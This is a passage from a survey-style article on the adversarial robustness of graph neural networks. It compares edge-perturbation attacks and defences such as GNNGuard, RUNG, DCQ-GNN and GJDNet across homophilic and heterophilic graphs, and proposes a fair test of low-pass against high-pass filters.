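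On the large citation graph ogbn-arxiv, which model looked safer depended on the attack. The table gives the share of target nodes that five edge changes caused each model to misclassify in an evasion attack. The SGA attack saves computation by using only a small part of the graph around the target. L¹D-RND is a simple baseline that picks edges by the nodes' degrees and features, without a surrogate.

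| Attack | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 36.7% | 34.7% |
| PR-BCD, computed on a GCN | 39.3% | 28.0% |
| SGA | 58.7% | 71.3% |

GraphSAGE appears clearly more robust than the GCN under PR-BCD but less robust under SGA, which does more damage to both models. An attack can only show a model's minimum vulnerability, so the SGA figures are the better estimate.

### Attacks designed for the defence

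An adaptive attack avoids the mismatch by targeting the victim model itself. Against GCN-Jaccard, for example, the attacker can choose edges that join nodes of different classes but with features similar enough that the defense won't delete the edges. Against a spectral filter, the attacker can compute gradients through that filter instead of through a GCN.

Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks tailored to each of seven popular defences, including GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard. Most of the defences were no more robust than an undefended GCN, or only marginally more. The defences' earlier good results had come almost entirely from tests using attacks that were not tailored to them.

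Few of the filters in earlier sections have faced a test like this.

| Study | Model under test | Main attacks | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | GPR-GNN, FAGCN, APPNP and others | Nettack, Metattack | No |
| Lei and colleagues | EvenNet | Metattack and MinMax on a GCN; DICE | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Mid-GCN | Metattack | No |
| Chang and colleagues | GCN-LFR | Nettack and untargeted attacks | No |
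| Yan and colleagues | DCQ-GNN | DICE | No |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues | GCN-SVD and six other defences | Attacks designed for each defence | Yes |
| Gosch and colleagues | GPR-GNN, ChebNetII, APPNP | LR-BCD and PR-BCD on the model itself | Yes |

Gosch and colleagues' results are the most useful for judging learned filters. After ordinary training, GPR-GNN, which has a flexible filter, was only slightly more accurate under a direct attack on Cora-ML than APPNP, which has a fixed low-pass filter. The tests in the table don't show whether EvenNet and Mid-GCN hold up equally well under direct attack.

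Running a standard attack directly against a defended model may not be enough to test it. Ngo and colleagues also ran PR-BCD this way and found only marginal differences from the version computed on a GCN. The defences may be strong, or the attack may have been poorly suited to getting around them, since a defence that deletes an edge leaves no gradient to show how that edge might do harm. Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks designed around each defence's mechanism because, they argued, real attackers often don't know the defence.

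### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues tried to remove the procedural differences that make papers hard to compare. They ran seven attacks, including L¹D-RND, against four undefended models and a range of defences, on six graphs. Each attack changed one to five edges for a chosen target. They repeated the tests on five random splits with three runs each, and tuned both victims and surrogates on clean validation data.

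Each run had 50 target nodes, all of which the victim model classified correctly before the attack. They were ten nodes with the highest degrees, ten with the lowest, ten the model classified most confidently, ten it classified least confidently and ten chosen at random. The reported percentage is the share of these targets that the model misclassifies after the attack, so lower is better for the defender.

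This measure differs from the accuracy figure used in most of the other studies, and it can favour a poor classifier. Suppose one model classifies 85% of nodes correctly and an attack flips 20% of those predictions. Its accuracy falls to 68%. Another model starts at 60% and the attack flips only 5% of its correct predictions, which leaves 57%. The second model looks four times as robust but is still less accurate under attack.

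On the three homophilic graphs, Nettack was the strongest attack overall, and GraphSAGE was the most resilient undefended model. Averaged over graphs and budgets, GraphSAGE misclassified 48.0% of targets under Nettack's poisoning, compared with 53.4% to 57.4% for the other three undefended models. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a separate channel for a node's own features helps, although GraphSAGE's result on ogbn-arxiv shows that it doesn't always help.

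Nettack's ranking fell sharply on the heterophilic graphs. The table shows the share of targets that a GCN misclassified after one edge change in an evasion attack.

| Attack | Cora | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 58.0% | 69.9% |
| L¹D-RND | 13.2% | 21.9% | 24.9% |

A single false edge chosen by PR-BCD fooled a GCN on more than two-thirds of the targets in Squirrel. Testing with Nettack alone would have suggested that the GCN was almost immune to such an edge. Nettack's surrogate averages over neighbours just as the GCN does, so a mismatch between low-pass and high-pass filters does not explain the difference. An attack can be weak for other reasons, and the only way to guard against this is to test with several attacks.

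Judging by the node counts, the benchmark's heterophilic results come from the versions of Squirrel and Chameleon that contain duplicate nodes, which could affect how easily an attacker misleads a model.

Two of the benchmark's findings help explain why earlier papers disagree. Tuning the victim model changed the results substantially. For GIN, it shifted the misclassification rate under SGA's poisoning by an average of 15 percentage points. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally more vulnerable. The choice of target nodes also mattered, because the attacks fooled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of high-degree nodes. Nettack's usual selection procedure ignores degree, so it can make both attacks and models look more extreme than they would on a denser graph.

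Results for the L¹D-RND baseline also suggest surrogate mismatch. On homophilic graphs, it was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models, but against defended models it was the strongest in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Sophisticated attacks seem to lose much of their advantage when the victim model does not resemble the one they were computed on.

### Defences that expect similar neighbours

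GNNGuard was the best defence on the benchmark's homophilic graphs, followed by GRAND. After one edge change, GNNGuard misclassified an average of 5.0% of targets under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning.

On Chameleon, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was zero under every attack because it deleted all the edges. This effectively turned the model into an MLP, so the result shows only that changing edges can't affect a model that doesn't use them. Whether deleting the edges was worthwhile depends on clean accuracy, which the misclassification rate doesn't measure.

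The same defence, GNNGuard, failed more harmfully in Zhu and colleagues' tests. It classified 67.2% of the FB100 targets correctly before Nettack's poisoning and 0.6% afterwards, while the MLP stayed at 57.8%. On heterophilic Snap Patents, GNNGuard's accuracy fell to 9.4%, compared with 30.0% for the MLP. On Cora, where neighbours usually share a class, GNNGuard still classified 58.3% of targets correctly after the attack.

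High homophily doesn't guarantee success either. The ACM network has an h of 0.82, but after Metattack changed 20% of its edges, Lei and colleagues measured accuracies of 62.2% for GNNGuard, 68.3% for the plain GCN and 85.7% for the MLP. Feature similarity is useful for testing edges only if it separates false edges from genuine ones on the graph in question.

Pro-GNN learns a cleaner graph using a similar assumption, plus the assumption that the graph is sparse and low-rank. Under Nettack it scored 33.9% on FB100 and 17.8% on Snap Patents, far better than GNNGuard but well below the MLP.

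RUNG, which reduces the influence of outlying neighbours when a node combines its neighbours, was the best defence on the benchmark's heterophilic graphs. With one edge changed, it kept misclassification below 3% for every attack under evasion, but the rate rose to between 6% and 21% under poisoning. The choice between evasion and poisoning can therefore matter as much as the choice of defence.

### DCQ-GNN and GJDNet

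Two more models from 2026 show how much a claim of robustness depends on the choice of baseline. The first is DCQ-GNN, Yan and colleagues' mixture of filters. The table gives accuracy on Pubmed after DICE changed a share of the edges. The last column gives the drop in accuracy when 20% of edges are changed, as a share of each model's clean accuracy.

| Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | Relative drop at 20% |
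|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 88.5% | 82.8% | 77.6% | 67.4% | 23.8% |
| FAGCN | 89.2% | 85.8% | 84.0% | 78.4% | 12.1% |
| BernNet | 89.5% | 87.6% | 86.2% | 82.4% | 7.9% |
| DCQ-GNN | 89.6% | 88.4% | 87.7% | 85.6% | 4.5% |

Yan and colleagues did not test an MLP, which ignores the edges. In Lei and colleagues' tests, which used the same proportions of training and test nodes, an MLP scored 85.6% on Pubmed. The GCN falls below that score once DICE has changed 5% of the edges, FAGCN at 10% and BernNet at 20%. DCQ-GNN only matches the MLP's score at 20%.

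DCQ-GNN's advantage over the other filters is real, but it may simply come from its all-pass channel, which carries a node's own features and which the model can weight more heavily where the edges are unreliable. DICE chooses its edges at random within its class rule, so the test gives little evidence of how DCQ-GNN would perform against an attacker who computes edges to target its filters and the weights it assigns to them.

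*GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares nodes with their neighbours instead of relying on a spectral filter. It maps the features into several smaller sets of learned features and makes the comparison in each set. It ignores neighbours whose similarity to a node is far from what is typical for that node, so a node whose neighbours are all dissimilar can keep them, whereas GCN-Jaccard would delete them. It is also trained so that each class occupies a compact region, which makes a disturbed node less likely to end up in the wrong class.

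Cui and colleagues tested the model against the MinMax attack on four homophilic and four heterophilic graphs, and it had the highest accuracy of ten models in most cases. The table compares the model with a GCN before the attack and after it changed 25% of the edges.

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GJDNet, clean | GJDNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 77.7% |
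| Pubmed | 85.9% | 62.5% | 88.2% | 68.0% |
| Cornell | 34.2% | 30.1% | 55.0% | 46.5% |
| Texas | 46.4% | 41.6% | 66.7% | 60.5% |
| Wisconsin | 40.5% | 36.5% | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Actor | 26.1% | 25.0% | 33.4% | 28.6% |

On all four heterophilic graphs, GJDNet lost more accuracy points than the GCN. It still finished ahead because it was far more accurate on the clean graphs, where the GCN had little accuracy to lose. So these results are clearer evidence of GJDNet's accuracy on heterophilic graphs than of its robustness. GCN-Jaccard also lost more points than the GCN on each of these graphs, about 1.6 to 2.1 times as many, but finished slightly ahead of it.

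GJDNet's neighbour filter seems to matter. Without it, the model's accuracy on Cornell after a 5% attack was 40.8% instead of 53.8%. But Cornell has only 183 nodes, so the classification of a few nodes can change the result considerably.

Once the attack on Pubmed reached 10% of the edges, GJDNet scored lower than SimPGCN, a defence that adds links between nodes with similar features. At 25%, SimPGCN scored 77.1%. Cui and colleagues did not test an MLP, which would probably have beaten both, since MLPs score about 86% on Pubmed in other studies. They describe no attack designed for GJDNet. Even the GCN's scores are hard to generalise, since after a 20% MinMax attack on Cora it scored 76.2% in their tests and 69.2% in Lei and colleagues' tests.

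### A fair test of low-pass against high-pass filters

A fair comparison would use two models that differ only in the sign of the neighbours' contribution:

output = (αI ± (1 − α)Â)XW

When α is 0.5, the plus sign gives a low-pass filter and the minus sign gives a high-pass one. Both models should have the same fixed α, the same single weight matrix, one layer and the same tuning effort. If the node and its neighbours had separate learned matrices, training could reverse the sign, and the test would no longer compare the two filters. Stacking layers would also complicate the comparison, because an edge would no longer cause equal and opposite changes in the two filters.

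A comparison of two models should use the same graph, features, labels, splits and budget for both. The false edges should be computed separately for each model, using several attacks, and the most damaging result should count. Also testing each model on the edges computed for the other would measure the surrogate mismatch directly. Evasion and poisoning need separate tests. The targets should be chosen without using either model's predictions, and the results should include clean accuracy and an MLP trained on the same labels.

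The graphs need to cover both patterns, because a high-pass filter on Cora would start with so little class information that its stability would not be evidence of robustness. Synthetic graphs with two classes are a useful control. In the earlier ±1 example, one false edge did as much damage to a low-pass filter among agreeing neighbours as to a high-pass filter among opposing ones, so a low-pass filter at h = 0.8 should be about as robust as a high-pass filter at h = 0.2. If it weren't, the difference would have to come from something the example leaves out, such as uneven degrees or how the models learn.

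The closest experiment to this design is Gosch and colleagues' on Citeseer, where GPR-GNN learned a low-pass filter when trained against one attack and a high-pass filter when trained against another. But each filter did best against the attack it was trained on, and the high-pass filter relied heavily on the node's own features, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sign.
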